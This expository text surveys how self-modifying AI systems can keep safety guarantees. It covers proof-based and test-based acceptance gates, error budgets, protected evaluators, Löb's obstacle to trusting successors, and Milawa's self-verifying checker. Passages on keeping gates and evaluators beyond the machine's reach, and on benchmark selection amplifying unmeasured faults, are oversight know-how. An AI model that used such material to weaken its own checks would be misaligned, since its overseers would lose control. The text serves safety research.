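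Even a better prover has to be given axioms. Some improvements need few of them. If a machine will run for many years, a rewrite that takes a moment to install and doubles the speed of part of the searcher is worth making, whatever the exact utilities are. Most useful changes need more axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to an AI that writes code. Whether the tool helps depends on how the underlying language model was trained and on which tasks it gets, and a tool that suits one agent may confuse another. Similarly, Ana's robot would need axioms about Ana to prove that a gentler way of waking her would improve her day.

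Steunebrink himself doubted that people could program such a machine, start it and then leave it alone. He expected that they would have to test it occasionally, as schools test children, and correct it.

### Tests in place of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with benchmark tests. It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights and some Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. Each of 80 rounds then produces a new agent:

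1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into its code, which creates a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and the more promising agents attempt more.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

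The fourth step is a very permissive gate, because a low score only makes an agent less likely to have offspring. Zhang and Hu's team chose this design because a poor agent can lead to a good one. The lineage of their best agent on one benchmark included two drops in score.

On SWE-bench, a set of problems from open-source Python projects, the first agent solved 20.0 percent of the tasks and the best solved 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had learned, for instance, to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts and let a model choose among them. The gains carried over when the agents used a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the first agent solved 19.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best solved 59.5 percent. The developers ran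 the agents in isolated environments under human oversight and found no evidence of harmful behaviour. They warned, however, that selecting agents by their benchmark scores could amplify faults that the benchmark does not measure.

The Polyglot results also show why a winning agent's score should be checked on more tasks. The best agent solved 38.0 percent of the 50 tasks used during the run, but 30.7 percent of the full benchmark. The first agent, which had not won any selection, solved about 14 percent of both. Some of the difference may be chance, but choosing the top scorer from many agents favours those that were lucky on the test.

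The developers did not let the machine change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. In later systems, more of this machinery can change. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes "Hyperagents", which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. In their work on introspection in language models, Zhang and colleagues describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves its evaluators along with its agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), evaluates an agent by its line of descendants. This is closer to Schmidhuber's comparison of whole futures, but it is still an estimate from test results.

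### A budget for wrong acceptances

Testing every change separately lets mistakes build up. Suppose a change that is not an improvement has a 5 percent chance of passing a test. If a machine tries 100 such changes and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99 percent.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, avoid this by setting a single error budget for the machine's whole life. With a budget of 5 percent, one valid schedule allows attempt number k an error of 5% / [k(k + 1)]:

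| Attempt | Allowed chance of a wrong acceptance | Total spent so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 3.33% |
| 3 | 0.42% | 3.75% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 4.00% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.55% |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 4.95% |

The total never reaches 5 percent. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), exactly 5% / (k + 1) remains after k attempts, including failed ones. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the chance that the machine ever accepts a change that is not an improvement is at most 5 percent, however many attempts it makes.

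This argument holds even if the attempts are not independent, so the machine may use all its earlier results to choose the next proposal. Once it has chosen, it must leave the candidate unchanged and compare the old and new programs on newly drawn cases. Reusing the results that made the candidate look good would again favor candidates that did well by luck.

In a 2026 revision of the paper, the team tried the method on a program that classifies images. The first proposal was a version of the program trained further with smaller adjustments. In 25,000 random draws from a pool of images, the new version alone was right 3,941 times and the old version alone 954 times, so the gate accepted the new one. The second proposal had looked 0.43 percentage points better in a preliminary test, but on fresh draws the corresponding counts were 401 and 405, and the gate rejected it.

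The evidence has a price. Suppose every case gets a score between 0 and 1, and a change raises the average by μ. For a simple test that compares averages, Wu and colleagues show that the gate accepts the change with probability at least 1 − β if the number of cases n satisfies

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

where α is the allowed chance of a wrong acceptance. For an improvement of 0.1 and an 80 percent chance of acceptance, about 2,030 cases are enough on the first attempt and about 4,540 on the hundredth. The shrinking allowance therefore only doubles the cost, but an improvement of 0.01 needs a hundred times as many cases.

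Whether the budget is worth using depends on the task. In one simulation, a gate that accepted any change that looked better on eight tasks made at least one wrong acceptance in 76.5 percent of runs. The budgeted gate made none in 2,000 runs but used about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary gate that allowed a 5 percent chance of error on every test also made none, with fewer evaluations than the budgeted gate. In a second set of simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with a wrong acceptance from 3–4 percent to about 0.2 percent. Nearly all the wrong acceptances it prevented were of changes that made no difference, and the machine scored lower because it also rejected more real improvements.

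A fixed error budget can eventually stop improvement. Suppose that no test result can be more than 1,000 times as likely under a real improvement as under a useless change. Then the chance of accepting a change on any attempt is at most 1,000 times that attempt's allowance. Since the allowances total at most 0.05, the expected number of accepted changes over the machine's whole life is at most 1,000 × 0.05 = 50. To keep improving, the machine has to collect stronger evidence on each attempt. A machine that accepts changes only after a sound proof has no such budget to use up.

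The method has a forerunner in medicine, where regulators may approve an update to prediction software if it is not much worse than the current version. If the limit is a loss of 1 percentage point per update, twenty approved updates could together make the software almost 20 points worse. Jean Feng and colleagues studied this problem, called bio-creep, in 2021. Wu and colleagues instead require each change to strictly improve on the version in use.

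### When the machine outgrows its data

A hospital may not have new patients for every test, so designers will want to reuse the same data. Reuse becomes dangerous if the machine can also make its own predictions more flexible. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) worked out when a self-modifying learner can still generalise from its data.

The answer depends on capacity, the largest number of cases that a family of prediction rules can label in every possible way. Suppose a robot uses the sign of a polynomial in the dose to predict whether a patient will feel sick. A straight line can match any pattern of yes and no for two different doses, and a polynomial of degree 9 can do so for ten. If the robot could have matched any ten records, its perfect match with the actual ten is no evidence about the eleventh patient. Raising the degree never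 makes the best fit worse, so a machine that scores itself partly on flexibility may keep raising it.

Wang and colleagues studied the guarantee that, given enough data from any fixed source, a learner will probably come close to the best rule available to it. They proved that a learner keeps this guarantee if and only if there is a limit on the capacity of the set of all rules its changes could ever lead to.

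In this model, the agent makes a change only after a formal proof that it would immediately raise the agent's utility. The proofs are valid, but they concern a score on a limited set of data, and the agent can still lose the ability to learn.

Under their remedy, the Two-Gate rule, each new version must beat the old one by a set margin on separate validation data, and its rules must belong to a family whose capacity people capped before seeing those data. The machine can then reuse the same validation data for every change. With high probability, each accepted change lowers the true error rate by at least a chosen amount. If the error rate starts at 30 percent, the best rule in the family has an error rate of 10 percent, and the chosen amount is 2 points, the Two-Gate rule can accept at most ten changes.

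The theorem assumes that all cases come independently from a source that never changes, which is doubtful for a hospital during a flu epidemic. It also requires either that the gate stay fixed or that every change to the gate preserve the cap. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this leads to a regress in which each guard needs another guard, and they do not claim to solve it. The Statistical Gödel Machine likewise keeps its evaluator, its test data and its record of the budget where the machine cannot rewrite them.

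### "Never" and "rarely"

| System | Accepts a change if | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | it proves that switching beats searching on | no accepted change is worse than waiting | the axioms are true |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the new agent runs and can still edit code | none for a single change | |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | fresh evidence passes that attempt's error limit | at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a non-improvement | the score stays the same, the evidence is representative and the gate is protected |
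| Two-Gate rule | it beats the old version by a margin and stays under the cap | with high probability, every accepted change lowers the true error | the source of data stays the same and the gate is protected |

The Gödel machine guarantees that a failure will never happen, given its axioms, while the statistical guarantee is only that failures are rare on what was measured. The difference matters most for rare, serious harms. Suppose a rewrite relieves Ana's pain better but makes her robot give a drug without a prescription once in a million decisions. Unless the score penalises such a dose very heavily, it barely changes the average, and a statistical gate will correctly accept the rewrite as an improvement. Wu and colleagues state that their result does not limit catastrophic losses.

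Tests can check for the forbidden dose directly, but they need many cases. A robot that gives this dose once in a million decisions, on average, still has about a 5 percent chance of making three million decisions without giving it. The short proof about the rules of Ana's robot covers every decision.

Nobody has axioms from which to prove that a new version will relieve Ana's pain, but a hospital can test this by asking her and other patients. So it makes sense for a gate to require both a proof that the new rules respect the prohibition and tests showing that the new version helps. The proof then needs no axioms about Ana's feelings, and the tests don't have to catch a prohibited dose that occurs once in a million cases. The designers would still have to keep both checks in a fixed core, or find a way for the machine to prove that a new checker is as trustworthy as the old one.

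## Trusting a successor that reasons with the same logic

A robot that acts only on proofs cannot prove that a successor acting only on proofs from the same axioms is as reliable as itself, though people can see at once that it should be. A new checker is therefore hard to approve even when it uses exactly the same logic as the old one, which ought to be the easiest case. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in a 2013 draft, which the announcement *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* presented as one of a series of open problems. The draft calls an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of very similar agents, which approve further similar agents, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

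### An agent that acts only on proofs

In their model, an agent has a goal and a logic, L. Suppose the goal of Ana's robot is that nobody ever gets a drug without a prescription. Safe(a) means "if someone does a, the goal is met". The robot does a only after finding a proof of Safe(a) in L.

Building a successor is one of the things the robot can do, so it needs a proof of Safe(build). The successor will follow the same rule with the same logic and goal. By reading its code, the robot can prove:

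- For every action b, if the successor does b, then L proves Safe(b).

To approve the successor, the robot needs a slightly different statement:

- For every action b, if the successor does b, then Safe(b).

The missing step is from "L proves Safe(b)" to "Safe(b)". Anyone who believes the axioms of L will readily take this step, but the robot can take it only if L proves that the first statement implies the second. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that if L proves this implication, L also proves Safe(b), whether or not b is safe.

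### Löb's theorem

Write Prov(X) for "there is a proof of X in L". Löb's theorem covers every logic that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. It states:

If L proves Prov(X) → X, then L proves X.

According to Löb's theorem, L can prove "if X has a proof in L, then X is true" only when it can also prove X. It therefore can't prove this for statements it can't settle.

The argument uses three facts about proofs:

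- (a) If L proves X, then L also proves Prov(X). A proof is a finite text, and checking it is a calculation that L can repeat.
- (b) L proves Prov(X → Y) → (Prov(X) → Prov(Y)). Joining a proof of X → Y to a proof of X gives a proof of Y.
- (c) L proves Prov(X) → Prov(Prov(X)). This is fact (a), carried out inside L.

It also needs a sentence S that is equivalent, in L, to Prov(S) → X. In words, S means "if this sentence has a proof, then X". Gödel's method for making sentences refer to themselves produces such an S for any X. Now suppose that L proves Prov(X) → X. Then L proves each of these lines:

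1. Prov(X) → X. This is the assumption.
2. S → (Prov(S) → X). This is half of the equivalence that defines S.
3. Prov(S → (Prov(S) → X)). Line 2 has a proof, so fact (a) applies.
4. Prov(S) → Prov(Prov(S) → X). This follows from line 3 by fact (b).
5. Prov(S) → (Prov(Prov(S)) → Prov(X)). This follows from line 4, again by fact (b).
6. Prov(S) → Prov(Prov(S)). This is fact (c).
7. Prov(S) → Prov(X). Line 6 supplies the extra condition in line 5.
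8. Prov(S) → X. This joins line 7 to line 1, and is the only use of the assumption.
9. S. Line 8 is exactly what S means, so the other half of the equivalence gives S.
10. Prov(S). Line 9 has a proof, so fact (a) applies.
11. X. This follows from lines 8 and 10.

The proof works for any statement X. For example, X could be Safe(b), where b is giving Ana fifty doses without a prescription. If L proved the missing step for every action, it would prove it for b, and by Löb's theorem it would also prove Safe(b). The robot would have the proof it needs to give the doses. Adding the missing step as an axiom makes things worse, because the robot could then justify any action. Restricting the axiom to statements about safety does not help, since those are the statements the robot acts on.

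If X is "0 = 1", the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. "If L proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "L does not prove 0 = 1", so a logic that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1.

The Löbian obstacle is this gap between what the robot can prove about its successor and what it must prove. It does not come from Rice's theorem, which concerns checkers that must judge arbitrary programs. The robot has to judge only one program, which may be an exact copy of its own.

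### Ever weaker successors

A logic can prove that a weaker logic is reliable. Let L0 be ordinary arithmetic. Let L1 be L0 plus the axiom "if L0 proves X, then X" for every statement X. Let L2 extend L1 in the same way, and so on. If L0 proves only true statements, so do all the others. A robot that uses L3 can accept what a successor that uses L2 proves, because L3 includes the axiom "if L2 proves X, then X" for every X.

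That successor can build one that uses L1, which can build one that uses L0. The robot with L0 can't approve any further successor of this kind. Starting with L1,000,000 allows a million successors before the same thing happens. Logicians can combine all the numbered logics into one that is stronger than any of them, but a robot that uses it still has to give its successor one of the numbered logics, such as L5,000, which allows only finitely many more successors. Extending the list with logics labeled by infinite numbers doesn't help either, because every descending sequence of these labels ends after finitely many steps.

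The successors can also prove fewer theorems than their parents. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows new branches after each cut. The player always wins, whatever the order of the cuts. L0 can prove this for any particular height of hydra, but not for all heights at once. L1 can, because L0 proves that L0 has a proof for every height, and L1 has the axiom that these proofs are right. So if a robot with L1 builds a successor with L0, the successor may reject a safe program that its parent would have accepted.

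### Two repairs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions in which the chain of successors never ends. The first replaces the descending list with an infinite one. Logic M0 has the axiom that whatever M1 proves is true, M1 has the same axiom about M2, and so on. All of them include ordinary arithmetic, so no successor uses a logic weaker than that.

The idea fails in this simple form. The logics differ only in their numbering, so adding 1 to every number turns a proof in M0 into a proof in M1. M0 can prove this, and it has the axiom that M1's theorems are true. It can therefore derive that its own theorems are true, at least for statements that don't mention the numbering, so M0 is inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

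The repair adds a condition to each axiom. In Mn, the axiom becomes "if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then whatever the next logic proves is true." (ZF is a standard set of axioms for set theory, strong enough for almost all of mathematics.) For any particular n, a robot that uses Mn can check the condition by routine calculation and then approve a successor that uses the next logic. But changing the numbering throughout an arbitrary proof requires the condition to hold for all n. That would mean that ZF is consistent, which M0 cannot prove, so M0 cannot derive the contradiction.

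The drawback is that M0, although consistent, is not sound. Assuming that ZF is consistent, M0 proves the false statement that ZF contains a contradiction. This is because M0 proves that the collapse would follow if the condition held for every n, and therefore that the condition fails for some n. This can matter in a hospital. Suppose a program searches through all proofs in ZF and locks the drug cabinet if it finds a contradiction. A robot that uses M0 can prove that the program will eventually lock the cabinet, although the program will search forever.

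Fallenstein's construction, called parametric polymorphism, avoids this false belief. It adds a symbol k to the logic, which stands for some whole number, but no axiom fixes which one. The new axiom is:

If k > 0 and this logic proves X(k), then X(k − 1).

The logic may rely on its own proofs as long as it reduces k by 1 each time. Löb's argument fails because the statement it derives is weaker than the one it starts from.

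A short induction shows that the axiom is consistent for every value of k. If k is 0, the axiom applies to nothing and so cannot be false. Suppose everything the logic proves is true when k is 7. Then the axiom is also true when k is 8, because it only says that theorems about k hold for 7.

Now suppose the robot may act at minute t only after proving that nothing forbidden happens up to minute t + k. Its successor takes over at minute t + 1 and may act only after proving the same up to minute t + 1 + k. If k is positive, the robot may rely on the successor's proof with k reduced by 1, so it can conclude that nothing forbidden happens up to minute t + 1 + (k − 1) = t + k, as required. If k is 0, it only has to show that its action at minute t is harmless. The robot can therefore approve a successor with the same logic and the same rule, and so can every later version.

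People outside the construction can substitute any number for k, so they can conclude that the machine is safe for as long as they like, but the machine itself can never conclude that it is safe forever. It is also unclear what k represents. A robot cannot look it up or measure it, and it is hard to say what someone who believed the axiom would believe about the world.

The construction lets a robot pass on a prohibition to its successors, but not a task for later, unless the designers state the task in some other way. Suppose the robot has to prove that someone will give Ana her painkiller by minute t + k. Since k might be 0, the robot can prove this only by giving her the painkiller now.

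Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted more than an endless chain. Their requirements included these:

1. An agent should approve successors similar to itself, with the same goal.
2. The successors' logics should not get weaker until they are useless.
3. An agent should be able to approve a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. This is the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. If a robot could work out every move of its successor in advance, the successor would hardly be cleverer.
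4. An agent should treat itself and its successors as ordinary parts of the world, and judge building a successor by its consequences, like any other action. This is the naturalistic principle.

Both repairs meet the first two requirements in the toy model. They also meet the third, since the robot proves something about every action its successor might take, so it need not know which one the successor will choose. They meet the fourth only in part. Building a successor falls under the same rule as giving a drug, but the model's worlds involve no chance, and the paper offered only a very crude extension to probabilities. It left open how a self-modifying agent that deals in probabilities should decide.

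### Does the robot need the missing step?

Designers could avoid the obstacle by giving the robot a separate rule for successors. The robot may build a successor if it can prove that the successor will act only after proving in L that the action is safe, and will apply the same rule to its own successors. The proof is easy for an exact copy because it only involves reading the code. By induction, every later version acts only on proofs in L. If L is sound, none of them breaks the ethical code.

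The conclusion relies on the soundness of L, but people draw it, and Löb's theorem does not stop them from reasoning in a stronger logic than the robot's. The argument is the same induction as for a sound gate. The main drawback is that no version may adopt a stronger logic. A new checker can still replace the old one if every statement it accepts also has a proof in L. The theorem prover Milawa replaces its checkers this way.

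In a 2013 online exchange with Fallenstein, a critic who worked on AI and program verification doubted that Löb's theorem mattered in practice. The critic argued that a machine can choose successors that are easy to reason about, for example by dividing the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, and can attach a proof of safety to each change. This would rule out some safe changes that have no proof, but the critic did not consider that a serious restriction.

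Fallenstein replied that work on the obstacle had started from the requirement of a proof for every change, and that the issue was not that a few safe programs lack proofs. The critic believed that a machine with this requirement would be safe because it accepts only changes with a proof. Fallenstein agreed, but pointed out that the machine could not use this argument about its own successor. She imagined a chain of a million AIs, in which each builds a cleverer one. Neither the designers nor the first AI could understand the millionth design in detail. They would have to argue that it is safe because the AI before it builds only safe AIs, because its own builder built only safe AIs, and so on. Ordinary verification follows what a given program does to its variables, so it does not help with a program that nobody has written yet.

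The reply shows that a machine can't use its designers' argument, but it doesn't show that the machine needs to. Under the separate rule, the robot only has to establish that its successor keeps the check, not that the successor is safe. The people who switch the machine on need the guarantee of safety, and they can have it. The objection therefore succeeds in the case of the 2006 proposal, where people choose the logic and the code.

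The obstacle returns when the robot judges an action that the separate rule does not cover. Suppose Ana's robot wants to leave her for an hour with a second robot of the same model. This isn't a self-modification, so the ordinary rule applies, and the robot needs a proof that leaving her is safe. It can prove that the other robot gives a drug only after proving the dose safe, but it cannot conclude from this that the dose is safe. The designers could extend the separate rule to handovers, but they would then have to think of every other way in which the robot might rely on a machine that reasons as it does, such as writing a program for the ward's computer or restarting an old copy of itself. The naturalistic principle was meant to make such a list unnecessary.

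Fallenstein's case for studying the obstacle also depends on how machines will justify their changes. In the interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (Muehlhauser, 2013), she said that a self-improving AI meant to be safe would probably use something very like formal proofs for most of its changes, to be confident enough in them. In the later exchange, she asked the critic to imagine a computer copy of his own brain making billions of small changes to itself, guided by careful human judgement. She expected the copy either to end up with different values or to stop early because it could not be sure enough of each change. The critic answered that people predict themselves and each other fairly well without proofs, so there may be a safe form of reasoning to which Löb's theorem does not apply.

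### Gödel machines and procrastination

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed in 2014 that an agent that treats its future versions as part of its environment can fail in two opposite ways. If it cannot infer that a statement is true because a future version has proved it, it rejects even obviously safe changes. If it can, it may put off a task forever, which they called the procrastination paradox.

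Suppose a robot must eventually lock the drug cabinet, and each evening it can either do so or leave the job to the next day's version of itself. It might reason that tomorrow's version will act only after proving that the cabinet will get locked, and that whatever that version proves is true, so it doesn't need to lock the cabinet today. Every later version reasons the same way, so the cabinet never gets locked, even though each version has a proof that it will be.

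Fallenstein and Soares argued that both problems matter beyond their model. The Gödel machine is an obvious candidate for having them, but whether it meets the obstacle depends on the rewrite. Suppose a change speeds up only the patient-care software, and the machine can show that it would make the same later rewrites at the same times with or without the change. Those rewrites then cancel out in the comparison, so the machine does not have to establish whether they are good.

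They do not cancel if the change speeds up the proof searcher. A faster searcher helps by finding proofs of good rewrites sooner. To count this as a benefit, the machine has to establish that a rewrite with a proof is good, which is the missing step for its own logic. The machine may therefore be unable to prove even that doubling the searcher's speed is worthwhile. The global optimality theorem remains true, but the machine may make far fewer rewrites than its designers hoped.

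### Stronger and stranger logics

In 2015, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar turned part of this theory into working software using HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL). Statements in HOL can be about properties and functions as well as individual things. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the principle "if X has a proof, then X" for proofs in ordinary HOL.

This does not contradict Löb's theorem, because Fallenstein and Kumar added an axiom to the logic in which they proved the principle. The axiom states that there is an infinite set so large that all the reasoning of HOL can take place inside it. Whatever HOL proves is then true inside the set, and they showed how to ensure that X means the same inside and outside. The proofs covered by the principle may not use the new axiom, so this is one step down the chain of weaker logics. With an infinite hierarchy of such sets, they could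 also implement a construction related to the one with k, for verifying systems that replace themselves.

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of this paper while assessing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had sponsored much of the work. One internal reviewer, in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), did not count the construction with k as a contribution because Fallenstein had proposed it earlier. In a published reply, MIRI explained that it had submitted the paper mainly for Kumar's work on the theorem prover. The achievement was therefore mainly in engineering, which is useful because a gate needs software that can handle such proofs.

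Other researchers have changed the logic instead of adding to it. In 2013, Nik Weaver proposed a logic for reasoning about which statements are "assertible". It verifies its own soundness in a limited sense, but it does not assume that every statement is either assertible or not, and it cannot prove that no contradiction is assertible. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), Seth Ahrenbach showed that the obstacle affects the most popular sets of axioms that philosophers and computer scientists use for knowledge and belief, and presented two sets that avoid it.

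Any logic that avoids the obstacle while keeping the missing step must drop something Löb's proof uses. If it drops fact (c), for instance, an agent may believe something without believing that it believes it. Designers would have to find out how much ordinary verification still works in such a logic, because every proof the gate requires would have to be written in it.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

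An agent that is only 99 percent sure of its own reasoning may avoid the obstacle altogether. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In Löb's proof, certainty about "if X has a proof, then X" leads to certainty about X. An agent that merely finds the first statement very likely is not forced to that conclusion.

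An agent also needs a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet settled, including statements about itself. Scott Garrabrant and several colleagues proposed a method called logical induction in 2016. Probabilities are usually considered sensible if no bookmaker can offer a set of bets that the agent will accept and is sure to lose money on. This test is too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker with a faster computer could always find such bets. Logical induction requires only that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits by betting against the agent while risking a limited amount.

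An agent that meets this condition learns to rely on its own future opinions. Roughly, if it learns that it will later give a statement a probability above 90 percent, it should already give the statement about that probability. This resembles the missing step, but it holds only approximately and in the long run. Demski and colleagues point out that the agent's early beliefs can be almost anything, since it hasn't had time to think. A robot that approved its first successor based on those beliefs would have no useful guarantee.

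### An agent with no reason to change itself

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport used probabilities to study when an agent has no incentive to modify itself. They describe an agent by its policy, a table that assigns an action to every observation. The agent chooses actions by expected utility, the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by the probability it assigns to each.

Many agents of this kind want to change themselves. In a standard puzzle, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. After the coin lands heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that decides by its latest information refuses. If that agent learns about the game before the toss, it will want to rewrite itself so that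 it pays.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this motive. The agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything, so it pays without having to rewrite itself. Of the theory's two versions, UDT 1.0 has the agent choose one action at a time, and UDT 1.1 has it choose its whole policy at once.

A simple theorem shows that an agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself if its utility depends only on its outward behaviour and not on how it thinks. For every policy that includes a self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without one, and the two have the same expected utility. For example, instead of rewiring itself with a soldering iron, a robot can pretend to do so and then act as the rewired robot would have acted. But this agent chooses its whole policy in one enormous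 calculation, so it never has to rely on a later decision that it cannot foresee.

UDT 1.0 does make later decisions, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased before the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its other choice is red, the expected value of red is $4 and that of green is $2, so it chooses red. Such an agent would gain from a modification that forced it to choose green both times.

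Demski and colleagues therefore assume that these failures do not occur. Their main theorem has five assumptions:

1. *Fairness.* Modifying oneself is worth exactly as much as pretending to, given that one would later act in the new way anyway.
2. *Limited changes.* A self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and cannot force further self-modifications.
3. *Faith in the later choice.* The agent expects its later choice to turn out at least as well as the best plan it could make now, even if it does not know what it will choose.
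4. *Coordination.* The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself also fits best with its present action.
5. *Self-knowledge.* The agent is certain that it will choose by the UDT 1.0 rule.

Suppose Ana's robot could rewrite in the evening what it will do if she wakes at night. By fairness, the rewrite is worth as much as some ordinary evening action combined with the new response, and so no more than the best combination of an evening action and a night response. By the third assumption, the robot expects to do at least as well if it takes the evening action in that best combination and leaves the matching response to be chosen at night. The last two assumptions ensure that its normal rule will choose that response. So the robot has no reason to prefer the rewrite to that evening action.

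Unlike a proof-based agent without a repair, this robot can rely on its later self without knowing what that self will do. However, this result depends heavily on the assumptions, and Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches. They compare the third assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The proof also requires an agent that can reason about its own expectations without contradiction, and the framework they cite for this is too demanding for any real computer.

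The conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because an agent that does not strictly prefer a change may still be indifferent to it and could make it at random. The theorem also leaves out the usual reason for self-improvement, which is to think faster or better. The agent in the model takes no time to find the best action, so it would gain nothing from a faster program. The theorem therefore describes an ideal agent with no need to improve, unlike the Gödel machine and its relatives, which were designed to improve themselves.

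An undated research note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to make the third assumption more realistic by letting the agent misjudge the value of its later choice by some amount ε. The error doesn't grow in the course of the proof, so the agent never expects to gain more than ε by modifying itself. For an agent that learns from repeated decisions, the note also gives conditions under which the average error shrinks towards zero.

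An average can shrink to zero while serious mistakes continue. If a robot makes serious mistakes on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it makes them on 10 percent of the first 100 days and 1 percent of the first 10,000, but they never stop. The note's guarantee of the best long-run results also requires the agent to explore by trying actions that do not currently look best, which on a hospital ward would include some treatments.

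## A theorem prover that verifies its own extensions

The theorem prover Milawa replaces its proof checker ten times as it starts up, and it provably accepts no false statement at any stage. Its designers needed a way to approve each new checker without examining every proof it would later accept, and designers of a self-modifying ethical machine need something similar.

### A small kernel and one demanding command

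Jared Davis developed Milawa as a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin. In *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, Davis (2009) began by asking who verifies the verifier. A checker that accepts only the smallest logical steps can be short enough for people to read and trust, but its proofs are enormous. A prover that takes large steps is practical, but it is too complicated for people to trust just by reading it, and such provers have occasionally "proved" statements that are not theorems. Using the powerful prover to verify itself would not be convincing either, and Davis compared this to asking someone "Do you ever lie?"

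Milawa therefore starts as a small program, the kernel, written in the programming language Lisp. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes a version of the kernel with 1,700 lines. About 800 of them define the level 1 checker, which accepts a proof only if every step is an axiom, an earlier theorem or an application of one of the logic's basic rules. The rest carries out commands, such as "check this theorem" or "define this function". The command `switch` replaces the checker with a new one.

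The kernel obeys `switch` only if it has already accepted a proof of what Davis calls the fidelity claim:

- Whenever the new checker accepts a proof of X, there is also a level 1 proof of X.

The current checker checks this proof. After the switch, the new checker checks all proofs, including the fidelity proof for its own replacement.

The fidelity claim always refers to level 1, not to the previous level, which prevents the kind of drift that raised the painkiller dispenser's limit from four doses to six. Nobody can change the meaning of "level 1". To state the claim, a user has to define the level 1 checker inside the logic, and the kernel stops with an error if that definition differs from its own code.

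### How level 2 gets in

The level 2 checker accepts 26 new rules. One of them infers "B or A" from "A or B". Level 1 has no such rule, but it has two others that can do the same job:

- *Propositional schema:* "not A, or A" is always available.
- *Cut:* from "A or B" and "not A, or C", infer "B or C".

A level 1 proof needs two extra lines:

1. A or B. This is given.
2. Not A, or A. This is the propositional schema.
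3. B or A. This is the cut rule applied to lines 1 and 2, with A in the place of C.

At level 2, this takes a single step. The checker just compares the two formulas and confirms that the halves have changed places.

To show that the shortcut is safe, Davis wrote a function that takes any level 1 proof of "A or B" and adds the missing lines. He then proved that the result is always a valid level 1 proof of "B or A". Each new rule has a function of this kind. Fidelity follows by induction over the steps of a level 2 proof, because if all the earlier steps have level 1 proofs, the function for the next step can use them to build a level 1 proof of that step.

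Nobody has to run these functions when using level 2. Moore explains in *Milawa* that proving the level 1 proof exists is enough. This saves steps. Another of the new rules, which regroups a statement with several "or"s, replaces eight level 1 steps each time a proof uses it.

The fidelity proof for level 2 could not use any of these shortcuts. It involves 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 gigabytes, although about 80 percent of its definitions and theorems are general groundwork. Davis and Myreen recall serious doubts early in the project about whether anyone could produce it in practice.

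### Up to level 11

Level 3 adds rules about equality. Later levels add splitting a problem into cases and rewriting expressions with known equations. At level 11, one step can apply a whole sequence of search strategies, so the "checker" is really a theorem prover. Davis and Myreen measured the effect on one moderately difficult lemma, with size counted in the ordered pairs from which Lisp builds its data:

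| Level | Size of the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | construction failed with over 25 GB of memory | |
| 2 | 8,289 million pairs | 8.7 hours |
| 3 | 4,310 million pairs | 1.5 hours |
| 7 | 222 million pairs | 31 minutes |
| 11 | 27 million pairs | under 3 minutes |

Level 1 could in principle prove every theorem that level 11 can. But level 11 can prove far more in practice, because many proofs at level 1 would need more memory than the computer has or take longer than people are willing to wait.

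Davis used the level 11 prover to find the fidelity proofs, including its own, before anyone had reason to trust it. The prover then wrote out each proof in the steps of the level below. A simpler checker examined every step, which avoided the circularity Davis had warned about. If the prover had made a mistake, the simpler checker would have rejected the proof instead of accepting a faulty new checker.

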